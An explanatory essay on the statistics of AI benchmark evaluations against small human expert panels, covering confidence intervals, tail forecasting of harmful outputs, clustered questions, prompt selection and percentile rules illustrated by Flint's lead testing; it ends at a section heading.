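In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found that it often took as many as 250 questions to rank similar models consistently, meaning in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80 percent of the time. They used existing answers from up to 470 models and ranked pairs of them again on small subsets of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with about 12,000 questions, no method of choosing ten questions correctly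 ordered two models two points apart more than 65 percent of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including random selection, were right more than 90 percent of the time.

Yauney and colleagues also compared models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, 51 percent of the comparisons among models with eight billion parameters were unlikely to come out the same way as on the full benchmark. A short test has the same difficulty separating a model from an expert who is two points better, though Yauney and colleagues did not test people. A percentile rank adds up such comparisons. The model at 45 percent on the invented test is five points, or one question out of 20, above the tenth expert.

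### Which intervals work in small evaluations

Many evaluators calculate intervals with the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, which is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a normal curve. For ten of twelve experts, it gives an interval of 62 to 104 percent. For twelve of twelve, it gives 100 to 100 percent, which implies no uncertainty despite the small sample.

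Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. For each value, they simulated 200 sets of pass/fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Because they knew the true accuracy in each simulation, they could count how many intervals contained it.

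The normal approximation's 95 percent intervals had coverage below 95 percent at every size. Coverage was still only 92.5 percent at 100 questions, and it was worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, with 10,000 resamples each, were also too narrow. Bayesian intervals that start from a uniform distribution and Wilson intervals both did well, even on very small sets. Wilson's method also uses a normal curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true proportion instead of from the observed result. The interval therefore never shrinks to a single point or extends below 0 or above 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues found that Clopper-Pearson intervals were safe but too wide.

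The simulation favored the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. To test whether this mattered, Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak. The Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces the evalstats software package, uses a harder set of cases. Its simulations fixed the pass rate at twelve values from 2 to 98 percent, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of pass rate and sample size. Extreme pass rates are common on safety tests, where a model may almost always fail or almost always refuse. The normal approximation is also weakest at these rates, because a small sample often contains no passes.

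| Method | Ten of 12 experts beaten | All 12 beaten | Coverage in Arawjo's simulations | Coverage with 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 62 to 104 | 100 to 100 | 82.6% | 69.1% |
| Wilson | 55 to 95 | 76 to 100 | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| Jeffreys | 56 to 96 | 81 to 100 | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 52 to 98 | 74 to 100 | 97.6% | 98.6% |

With 15 items, nearly a third of the nominal 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation missed the true value. In the worst combination of pass rate and sample size, its coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) was 16.6 percent. The lowest coverage was 90.8 percent for Wilson, 89.0 percent for Jeffreys and 95.0 percent for Clopper-Pearson. The ordinary bootstrap did about as badly as the normal approximation, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. On small samples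 drawn from real benchmark results, Wilson, Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson all had coverage above 95 percent. The normal approximation did better on these samples but still fell short, with coverage of 84.9 percent at 15 items.

These results apply directly to percentile ranks without ties, because each expert is either below the model or not, just as each answer is either right or wrong. The Wilson or Jeffreys interval is a good default. Clopper-Pearson is better when an evaluator must guarantee at least 95 percent coverage, and in Arawjo's simulations its intervals were only about a tenth wider than Wilson's. The results apply less well to thresholds, since both studies simulated averages and proportions but not percentiles. For a threshold, the interval from order statistics is safer because its coverage is calculated in a way that holds for any population.

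Clopper-Pearson's coverage guarantee holds at any sample size, so an interval can be reported for twelve experts. Evalstats does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, but that cutoff is a design choice, which Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by the simulations. An interval from 52 to 98 is a valid result, and its width shows how little can be concluded from the sample.

The same methods apply to the model's score. If the model got 9 of 20 questions right on the invented test, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on questions of that kind is 26 to 66 percent. It would beat six of the twelve experts at 26 percent and all twelve at 66 percent. This range exaggerates the uncertainty in its rank, because the experts answered the same 20 questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered their scores too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired analysis when two models have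 answered the same questions, so that shared difficulty cancels out. An evaluator could compare the model with each expert this way, but would need the experts' answers to each question.

Published comparisons often give an interval for only one of the two scores. On a virology test with images, Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and plots a bootstrap interval around it, but treats the human expert average of 0.221 as exact. The gap here is so large that an interval around the human average would be unlikely to change the conclusion. For a model that scores close to the human average, the uncertainty in that average could easily be larger than the uncertainty in the model's score, since there are usually fewer experts than questions.

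### Estimating percentiles beyond the sample

An evaluator who wants the 95th or 99th percentile of experts but has only twelve can fit a curve to their scores and read the percentile off it. This parametric approach uses all twelve scores instead of the two nearest the threshold. If the invented experts' scores follow a normal curve, the interval for their 80th percentile narrows from 30–65 to roughly 35–59.

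The gain depends on how accurate the assumed curve is. The invented scores have a mean of 30.4 and a standard deviation of 16.0, with two experts well above the rest. They could plausibly follow a normal curve or a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the scores follow a normal curve.

| Percentile | Normal curve | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 43.9 | 41.8 |
| 95th | 56.8 | 63.5 |
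| 99th | 67.7 | 90.5 |

At the 80th percentile, where there are experts' scores on both sides, the curves differ by about two points. At the 99th they differ by 23 points, and twelve scores are too few to tell which curve is right. Evaluators therefore need a fitted curve most at the extreme percentiles, where it is least trustworthy.

Extreme value theory lets an analyst avoid choosing a curve for the whole population. For a wide range of distributions, the far tail takes one of only three general forms, so the analyst can fit the tail alone and extend it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a problem on a much larger scale than a panel of experts. A developer may test a model on a few hundred requests and then deploy it to answer billions. The paper uses a small number of tests to try to predict the most dangerous response to a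 large number of requests.

They measured each request by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behavior. A request that produces a refusal in one test may still have a small chance of producing useful instructions, so this probability carries more information than a single pass or fail. They transformed each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p). In the tail, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should then fall along a nearly straight line. If Q is the score that one request in *n* exceeds, the line is

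log(1/n) = aQ + b

Jones and colleagues estimated *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line to larger values of *n*.

The misuse experiments used model-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. The tail method used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, a log-normal model was fitted to every result in the test set. The tail method's forecasts were off by a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50, on average, compared with 10^2.4, or about 250, for the log-normal model. The tail method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time and the log-normal model 72 percent of the time. An underestimate is the worse mistake for safety because it makes a model look safer than it is.

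The tail method came within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of forecasts. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on ten values are sensitive to which requests are in the test set, and that the set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They also assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution.

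*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each request in a sample, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk among *n* future requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. This is the same calculation as for the highest of twelve experts. If one request in a thousand exceeds τ, a thousand independent requests have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does.

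These methods suit a developer that describes a model's own harmful responses, because it can generate hundreds of prompts and measure each one repeatedly. They are unsuitable for a panel of twelve experts, because the ten highest scores are nearly the whole sample and so provide little information about the tail, and each score is a noisy result from one attempt. A line fitted to a few scores in the middle of the scale would also not account for the 100 percent limit on test scores. A developer that needs the 95th percentile of experts has to recruit more of them or, if it cannot, should choose a percentile that its sample can support.

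## When questions or people are not interchangeable

An interval calculated from twelve experts' scores treats the twelve as a random sample from a larger population of experts. Some of the same conclusions require only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which reordering the scores doesn't change their joint probability. The order in which people took the test then gives no information about how well they did.

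*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives two common ways to get exchangeable scores: picking people at random from a finite list, and drawing scores independently from one distribution. Exchangeable scores don't have to be independent. An unusually hard set of questions would lower thirteen experts' scores together, but each expert would still have the same chance of finishing first.

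Developers, however, test the experts who are available, willing and affordable, and the questions are the ones that somebody thought of writing.

### What exchangeability guarantees

Makkonen and Pajari's argument for type 6 requires only exchangeability. If there are no ties, a thirteenth expert who is exchangeable with the first twelve is equally likely to finish in any of the thirteen places. The chance of beating the tenth-lowest of the first twelve scores is therefore 3/13, or 23.1 percent, and the chance of beating the eleventh-lowest is 2/13, or 15.4 percent. The term "80th percentile" suggests a 20 percent chance, which no single expert's score gives exactly.

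An evaluator could reach 20 percent exactly by choosing at random, using the tenth score six times in ten and the eleventh score four times in ten, but nobody would want to set a safety threshold that way. Type 6 instead averages the two scores with the same 60:40 weights. Its 20 percent is only approximate here because the chance at the averaged score need not equal the weighted average of the chances at the two scores.

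Conformal prediction, a method for putting error margins around a program's predictions, relies on the same fact. Suppose an analyst tests a program that predicts house prices on *n* houses that were not in its training data, then sorts the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. If the next house is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to fall in any of *n* + 1 places. The analyst uses the error at position 0.8(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the margin, which covers the next error with a probability of at least 80 percent. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives this guarantee from permutation tests and shows that it requires only exchangeable data.

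With twelve experts, 0.8 × 13 is 10.4, which rounds up to 11, so the conformal limit is the eleventh-lowest score, 55. The probability that the next expert scores no higher than this limit is 11/13, or 84.6 percent. That is within the range that *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives for untied scores, from the chosen 80 percent to 80 percent plus 1/13. At 95 percent, 0.95 × 13 is 12.35, which rounds up to 13, but there are only twelve scores, so the method gives no upper limit.

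Rounding up suits an analyst who wants to cover the next observation, but it raises the threshold from 40 to 55, which doesn't suit a developer who wants an early warning. That developer should round down to the tenth score and state that another expert would beat it 23 percent of the time.

These probabilities are averages over many possible samples of twelve. In about 27 percent of samples, the eleventh score is below the population's 80th percentile. An evaluator who wants protection against an unlucky sample therefore needs a confidence interval for the threshold.

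### How much a departure can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the damage when observations are not exchangeable. They measure the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the scores are independent and the *i*-th expert's distribution is at distance dᵢ from the newcomer's, the loss of coverage is at most

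(1/(n + 1)) × Σ(2dᵢ − dᵢ²)

Suppose eight of the twelve experts come from the same population as the newcomer, and the other four come from a population at a distance of 0.3 from it. Each of those four adds 0.51 to the sum, so the loss is at most 2.04/13, or 15.7 percentage points. The chance that the newcomer scores no higher than the eleventh expert could then be as low as 69 percent, instead of 84.6 percent. If all twelve experts were at a distance of 0.3, it could be as low as 38 percent.

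The result is reassuring for small departures, because a few unusual experts can't ruin the guarantee. But it is hard to apply to twelve people, since an evaluator would need far more data to estimate the distances. It also doesn't give the direction of the error. The newcomer's chance of beating the threshold is higher than the rank result implies if they come from a stronger population than the twelve, and lower if they come from a weaker one.

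It matters whether the twelve experts can represent other experts and the questions can represent other questions. The model does not need to be exchangeable with the experts for any of this.

### Questions that come in clusters

TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of its 52 protocols. An expert who has often run a protocol will probably do well on all three, and one who has never used the technique will probably do badly. Three answers about one protocol therefore contain less information than answers about three different protocols.

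Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. If each cluster has *m* questions and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision. With three questions per protocol and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 156 questions are as precise as 78 unrelated ones.

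| Correlation within a protocol | Design effect | Effective number of questions | 95% interval for a score of 48.44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 156 | 41 to 56 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 111 | 39 to 58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78 | 38 to 59 |
| 1 | 3 | 52 | 35 to 62 |

The score in the last column is GPT-6 Astra's, and the intervals are Wilson intervals for a single run with each answer marked right or wrong. If we treat OpenAI's threshold of 36.4 percent as exact, Astra is clearly above it unless the correlation exceeds about 0.75. A model that scored 45 percent would be clearly above it only if the correlation were close to zero.

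Clustering also makes each expert's score noisier, which raises the threshold. For experts who all have a 25 percent chance of answering each question correctly, halving the effective number of questions to 78 raises the 80th percentile from about 28 percent to about 29 percent.

OpenAI has not published the correlation, and other benchmarks are a poor guide because their correlations vary so much. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.896 across 30 models. This produced a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark's thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for the correlation raised the 95 percent margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, too wide to separate three leading models that were within a point of one another.

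At the other extreme, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro into 14 subjects. For the models ranked third and fourth, the correlation was 0.0002 and the design effect only 1.19. One reason is that the paper measured the correlation in the difference between the two models' answers, which cancels out any difficulty they shared.

The clustered standard error estimates the loss directly from the answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

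SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s̄ is the mean score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers from the same cluster. If answers about a protocol tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For real models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

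Resampling whole clusters is an alternative that also works for percentiles. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, includes a bootstrap of this kind. For TroubleshootingBench, an evaluator would take these steps:

1. Draw 52 protocols at random from the 52, with repeats allowed, and keep all three questions for each.
2. Recalculate the score of the model and of every expert on the drawn protocols.
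3. Recalculate the experts' 80th percentile and the model's margin over it.
4. Repeat thousands of times and report the middle 95 percent of the margins.

Because the model and the experts get the same protocols in each resample, shared difficulty largely cancels out, as in any paired comparison. Resampling protocols captures only the uncertainty from the choice of protocols, not the uncertainty from having only twelve experts.

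Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. With fewer, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent of the time. TroubleshootingBench, with 52 protocols, is barely above the minimum. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither ordinary nor clustered intervals had the right coverage on small data sets, but intervals from a Bayesian model did. The model gives each cluster its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and estimates from the data how widely the rates are scattered.

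An evaluator also has to decide what the clusters are. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, who argue that this depends on how the researchers drew the sample and not only on whether answers are correlated. OpenAI's scientists started from protocols, so an evaluator should cluster by protocol when making a claim about other protocols, but not when making one about further questions on the same 52 protocols. If some scientists contributed several protocols, it may be better to cluster by scientist, which would give fewer than 52 clusters.

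Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. A model that takes a 20-question test eight times produces 160 answers, but to only 20 questions. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the standard error from the 20 averages. More runs remove only the noise from the model's inconsistency between runs. In Miller's example, where the questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

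People can cluster in the same way. Suppose the twelve experts came from four laboratories, three from each, and whether an expert scores below the model had a within-laboratory correlation of 0.5. The twelve would provide as much information as six independent experts, and the interval for a model that beat ten of the twelve would be much wider than 52 to 98.

### People who answered different questions

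Some human baselines come from experts who each answered only part of a test. SecureBio's *Molecular Biology Capabilities Test* has 200 multiple-choice questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, defines the human score as the median of biologists who answered a subset relevant to their expertise. It reports that score as 33.0 ± 0.0 percent, although another group of biologists could have had a different median. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the human reference on a SecureBio test also comes from subsets chosen for each expert, while the model took the full set.

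An invented example shows how a percentile rank can be distorted when experts answer different questions. Half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard. Experts A and B answer only the easy half, and C and D answer only the hard half. The model answers every question and gets 75 percent of the easy ones and 25 percent of the hard ones right, for an overall score of 50 percent.

| Expert | Questions | Expert's score | Model's score on the same questions | Expert's estimated score on the whole test |
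|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 60 | 75 | 37 |
| B | Easy | 55 | 75 | 33 |
| C | Hard | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| D | Hard | 30 | 25 | 55 |

The model's overall score of 50 percent beats only C and D, so its percentile rank appears to be 50. But on the questions each expert answered, the model beats A, B and C and loses only to D, so its rank in this matched comparison is 75. The overall comparison is wrong for three of the four experts, because it counts a win over D and omits the wins over A and B.

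A matched comparison is simple, and any developer with the answers to individual questions can make one. It doesn't produce a single percentile threshold, because the score to beat differs for each expert, but the developer can require the model to beat a given share of the experts. The question subsets are usually short, so each comparison is noisy.

The last column of the table comes from an item response model, which estimates people's abilities and questions' difficulties together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a harder question divides everyone's odds of success by the same factor. The AI model's odds are 3 to 1 on the easy questions and 1 to 3 on the hard ones, so the factor is nine. Expert A's odds of 1.5 on the easy questions therefore become 0.167 on the hard ones, a 14 percent chance of success, which gives A an average of 37 percent. On these estimates, the AI model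 again scores higher than everyone except D.

Those estimates assume that the hard questions are harder by the same amount for experts as for the model, but there is reason to doubt this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fitted statistical models of this general kind to the results of 22 language models. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the difficulty of questions on the science test GPQA-Diamond was only weakly related to the difficulty their writers had assigned. Humans and language models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for humans.

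A safer design gives all the experts some of the same questions, so that the evaluator can estimate difficulty from human answers alone. Without this overlap, the evaluator can't tell whether virologists scored low because the virology questions were hard or because those virologists were weak. A matched comparison avoids the problem because it never compares experts with one another.

Matching each expert to familiar questions also changes the meaning of the baseline. Most biologists would probably score lower on all 200 questions than on those in their own field. So a model that equals the median of specialists answering questions in their own fields has done something few individual biologists could. That may be the right baseline for a developer worried about a model replacing a whole team, but readers need to know which baseline the developer used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting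 standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to disclose important differences between the human test and the model's.

### Mixed specialties and long recruitment

Even when all the experts answer the same questions, the mix of people may not match the population the developer has in mind. Suppose the four virologists in the invented twelve-expert example scored 30, 40, 55 and 65, and the other eight were geneticists. A model that scores 45 percent beats all eight geneticists but only two of the four virologists. Its overall percentile rank of 83.3 depends on the panel having twice as many geneticists as virologists.

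If the developer wants to describe a population with equal numbers of virologists and geneticists, it can weight the scores so that each virologist counts for 12.5 percent of the total and each geneticist for 6.25 percent. The model's percentile rank then falls to 75. The weighted 80th percentile, defined as the lowest score with at least 80 percent of the weight at or below it, is 55. Without weights, the same rule (type 1) gives 40, so weighting moves the model from above the threshold to below it.

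Weighting by group corrects for the wrong mix of groups only if the people tested are typical of their own group. It also reduces precision. The effective sample size under unequal weights is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 10.7 instead of 12.

Evaluators can also report each group separately. Barber and colleagues describe a version of conformal prediction, called Mondrian, that assumes exchangeability only within groups. If virologists are exchangeable with one another, a fifth would have a one in five chance of beating the best of the four, so the top score of 65 is exactly the 80 percent mark. That mark depends on one person's score, so with twelve people it is more informative to report that the model beat all eight geneticists and two of the four virologists.

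Recruiting over many years creates a similar problem, but without clear groups. Dyno Therapeutics has given its RNA design challenge to people since 2018, and machine learning for biology has changed greatly in that time. If recent participants tend to score higher than early ones, the 75th percentile of all 57 participants is too low a bar for comparing a model with today's labor market.

For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older observations, for example by multiplying the weight by a constant for each step back in time. If the 57 people were spread evenly over nine years and the weight fell by a fifth with each year back, the effective sample size would be about 44. The guarantee requires weights that don't depend on the scores. If the scores are exchangeable after all, the weights reduce precision but don't weaken the guarantee.

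Anthropic could check for drift more directly by comparing early participants' scores with recent ones. With 28 or 29 people in each half, the comparison would clearly show only a large change, which is the kind that would make the benchmark misleading.

### Hand-picked prompts

When a percentile describes a model's own harmful responses, the sample consists of prompts instead of people. Developers seldom choose these prompts at random. They usually pick requests that are likely to produce harmful responses, which helps them find faults but means the test set doesn't represent any wider population of prompts.

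OpenAI reports both kinds of test for GPT-5.5. It built one set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic. On the harassment prompts in that set, 17.8 percent of GPT-5.5's responses broke the company's rules. On a broadly representative sample of user conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 percent of the model's turns would be flagged as potentially breaking its harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI acknowledges that its traffic estimates can be significantly biased, but the two figures measure different things regardless of that bias.

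A high percentile is especially sensitive to the mix of prompts. Suppose a test has 54 ordinary prompts with harm scores below 10 and six jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) with scores above 70. The 95th percentile is above 70. If the tester adds 90 more ordinary prompts that also score below 10, the jailbreaks make up only 4 percent of the set, and the 95th percentile drops below 10 even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

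Near copies of a prompt also reduce the number of independent results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the design effect to families of related prompts. If 60 prompts consist of twelve families of five, and the model treats all five prompts in a family alike, the test has only twelve independent results. The highest harm score is then a 95 percent upper bound for about the 78th percentile of harm, rather than the 95th, as it would be with 60 independent results.

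Kaur calculates that it takes 299 harmless responses to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, is large enough. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent. A design effect above 1.74 would reduce AdvBench's effective size to below 299.

How developers select prompts can also make comparisons between models unfair. If a developer keeps the prompts its old model failed on, the old model will tend to look worse on that set than a new model that is equally harmful but fails on different prompts. Likewise, choosing questions because earlier models got them wrong will tend to lower a similar model's percentile rank among human experts, even if its general ability is the same as theirs.

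Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of claim in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A descriptive claim reports what happened in the test, an inferential claim extends that result to a wider population, and an evaluative claim concludes that one system is safer or better. They argue that an attack success rate estimates something beyond the test only if the researcher specifies a threat model, which includes a probability distribution over the harmful requests of interest. A percentile also requires a specified threat model to estimate anything beyond the test.

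A developer that knows how often each kind of request occurs in real use can weight the prompts accordingly, as with the virologists and geneticists. But frequency in ordinary use doesn't predict deliberate misuse well, because an attacker will keep using whichever prompt works. Any percentile is the wrong summary for that threat. A single reproducible harmful response shows that the model can produce it, however the tester found the prompt.

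### Does a fixed benchmark need a population?

A developer might reply that none of this matters because a benchmark is a fixed measuring instrument, like a kilogram weight, which nobody treats as a random sample of weights. On this view, the 156 questions define the test, the 36.4 percent threshold is a fixed number, and the only open question is whether a model exceeds it.

The reply has some support in statistics. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they leave out uncertainty from the choice of questions. The same data can show a clear difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer that wants to know only whether a new model does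 better than the last one on the same test can use the narrower intervals, which must still allow for differences between runs.

With a human baseline, there are two fixed sets, the questions and the people, and a claim can go beyond either of them.

| Claim | Must the questions represent others? | Must the experts represent others? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored above 36.4% on these questions | No | No |
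| The model beat ten of these twelve experts on these questions | No | No |
| The model would beat most other experts on these questions | No | Yes |
| The model would beat most of these experts on new protocols | Yes | No |
| The model is better at troubleshooting than 80% of experts | Yes | Yes |

The reply holds only for the first two claims. They are useful for tracking progress, and a developer can legitimately decide in advance to investigate any model that scores above 36.4 percent. But the number would work just as well for that purpose if OpenAI had chosen it without testing anyone. Experts are tested to tie the number to what skilled people can do, and a reader who takes the threshold as evidence about experts in general is relying on the last claim in the table.

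Critics of the wider claims also have a fair point, because Miller assumes that the questions come from an infinite, unseen population, and nobody drew TroubleshootingBench's protocols from one. The closest equivalent is the set of protocols that similar scientists would have contributed if OpenAI had asked them. An interval based on that idea accounts for chance in which protocols the scientists wrote, but not for the possibility that planning an attack requires different skills from fixing a failed experiment. Neither a different quantile formula nor more questions of the same kind would account for that possibility.

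## Fixing the percentile rule in advance, as water and clinical testing do

American water utilities and clinical laboratories make decisions from percentiles of small samples and follow written rules for calculating them. Utilities compare the 90th percentile of lead in tap water with a legal limit. Laboratories use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of healthy people's results to mark the range that doctors treat as normal.

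### The 90th percentile of lead in tap water

The Lead and Copper Rule, a federal regulation from 1991, requires each utility to sample water from the homes most at risk, such as those with lead pipes. If the 90th percentile of the samples is above the action level, long set at 15 parts per billion, the utility must warn residents and treat the water to make it less corrosive, and it may also have to replace pipes.

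Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements and action level*, a water utility finds the 90th percentile by numbering its results from lowest to highest, multiplying the number of samples by 0.9, and taking the result at that position. In an example from Wisconsin DNR's *Lead and Copper Rule Understanding Test Results and Calculating the 90th Percentile*, a utility with ten samples uses the ninth-lowest result, 18.6 ppb, which is over the limit.

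Very small samples have separate instructions. With five samples, 0.9 × 5 is 4.5, so the utility averages the two highest results. With fewer than five, it uses the highest result, which is the most cautious choice.

Standard monitoring requires 100, 60, 40, 20, 10 or 5 samples, depending on how many people the utility serves. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a whole number for each of these except 5. *Beware the Argument*, a post on the statistics blog Theory meets practice, notes that the regulation doesn't cover other sample sizes, where the result may be a fractional position such as 63.9. The post argues that the rule's older wording implies rounding up, as in type 1. That wording treated a 90th percentile above the limit as equivalent to more than 10 percent of samples being above it, which is always true under type 1. The current text still doesn't cover other sample sizes.

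### The two excluded samples in Flint

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without adding chemicals to control corrosion. Langkjær-Bain describes the testing that followed in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*. A city of more than 100,000 people needed 100 samples, but recent estimates put Flint's population below 100,000, so officials decided that 60 would be enough. The city collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015.

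Eight of the 71 samples, or 11.3 percent, were above the 15 ppb limit. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality then told the city to remove two of the eight, which measured 20 and 104 ppb. That left six high samples out of 69, or 8.7 percent, and the 90th percentile fell below the limit.

Published recalculations show the same direction of change but give different numbers. Langkjær-Bain reports a fall from almost 19 ppb to 12, while SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) reports a fall from 18 to 13. The first pair matches type 5 and the second matches type 2, the SAS default. SAS's article lists all 71 results, so anyone can calculate the percentile under the other definitions.

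| Hyndman-Fan type | All 71 samples | Without the 104 or the 20 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 15.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 13 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 13 |
| 7 | 18 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 19 | 16 | 12.4 |

The full sample's percentile is above 15 ppb under all nine definitions, and the reduced sample's is below it. The exclusions therefore changed whether Flint had to act, whichever formula was used.

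If the department had removed only one of the two samples, the choice of formula would have determined whether the city exceeded the limit. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) worked out this case and got 15.5 ppb, still above the limit. But the regulation's method uses the 63rd result (0.9 × 70 = 63), which is 13 ppb and below the limit. Four of the nine definitions also give a value below the limit, and the other five give one above it.

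SAS explained in a follow-up article that its figure differed from Langkjær-Bain's because software packages define percentiles differently. But the article describes SAS's default definition backwards, as Technology Tales did. That description would give 15.5 ppb for the full sample, whereas the program printed 18.

Even the reduced sample was weak evidence that the water met the standard. SAS's 95 percent confidence interval for the sample's 90th percentile runs from 8 to 43 ppb. Virginia Tech researchers and residents collected 271 separate samples and found a 90th percentile of 26.8 ppb. The volunteers who took part may have had worse water than average, but the researchers couldn't target homes with lead pipes either.

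### Choosing a formula and choosing observations

Both exclusions had some basis in rules written years earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water* (2007) barred sampling from taps with devices that remove contaminants. It also let a state invalidate a sample from an ineligible site if the state gave its reasons in writing. The 104 ppb sample came from a home with a filter, and the 20 ppb sample came from a business. According to Michigan Public, the rule excludes filtered homes because their results may be too low, but in Flint the department used it to discard the highest result.

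The department did not hold the other samples to the same standard. City officials later admitted that they didn't know which homes had lead service lines, so many of the low results may have come from ineligible homes too. If an audit had disqualified ten of the 63 low samples as well as the two high ones, six of the remaining 59, or 10.2 percent, would have been above 15 ppb, and Flint would have exceeded the limit. The city would also have been one sample short of its minimum of 60, and the regulation requires replacement samples when exclusions leave fewer than the minimum.

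Excluding observations can move a percentile further than changing the formula. At the 90th percentile, the interpolating definitions differ by at most 0.9 of a place in the sorted list. Removing one result above the percentile lowers its position in the original list by 0.9 of a place, so removing two lowers it by 1.8. Removing a result below the percentile raises its position by only 0.1, so offsetting the removal of one high result requires removing nine low ones.

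The same thing can happen to a threshold set from experts' scores. For the twelve invented experts, type 7 puts the 80th percentile at 38 percent correct. Without the two strongest experts it falls to 30, and without the two weakest it rises to 43. A model that scores 42 percent would be above the original threshold but below the one set without the two weakest experts. A developer might say it dropped those two because they hadn't made a serious effort. That may be true, but if it decides this after seeing the scores, it can choose whose effort to doubt.

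### Reference intervals in clinical laboratories

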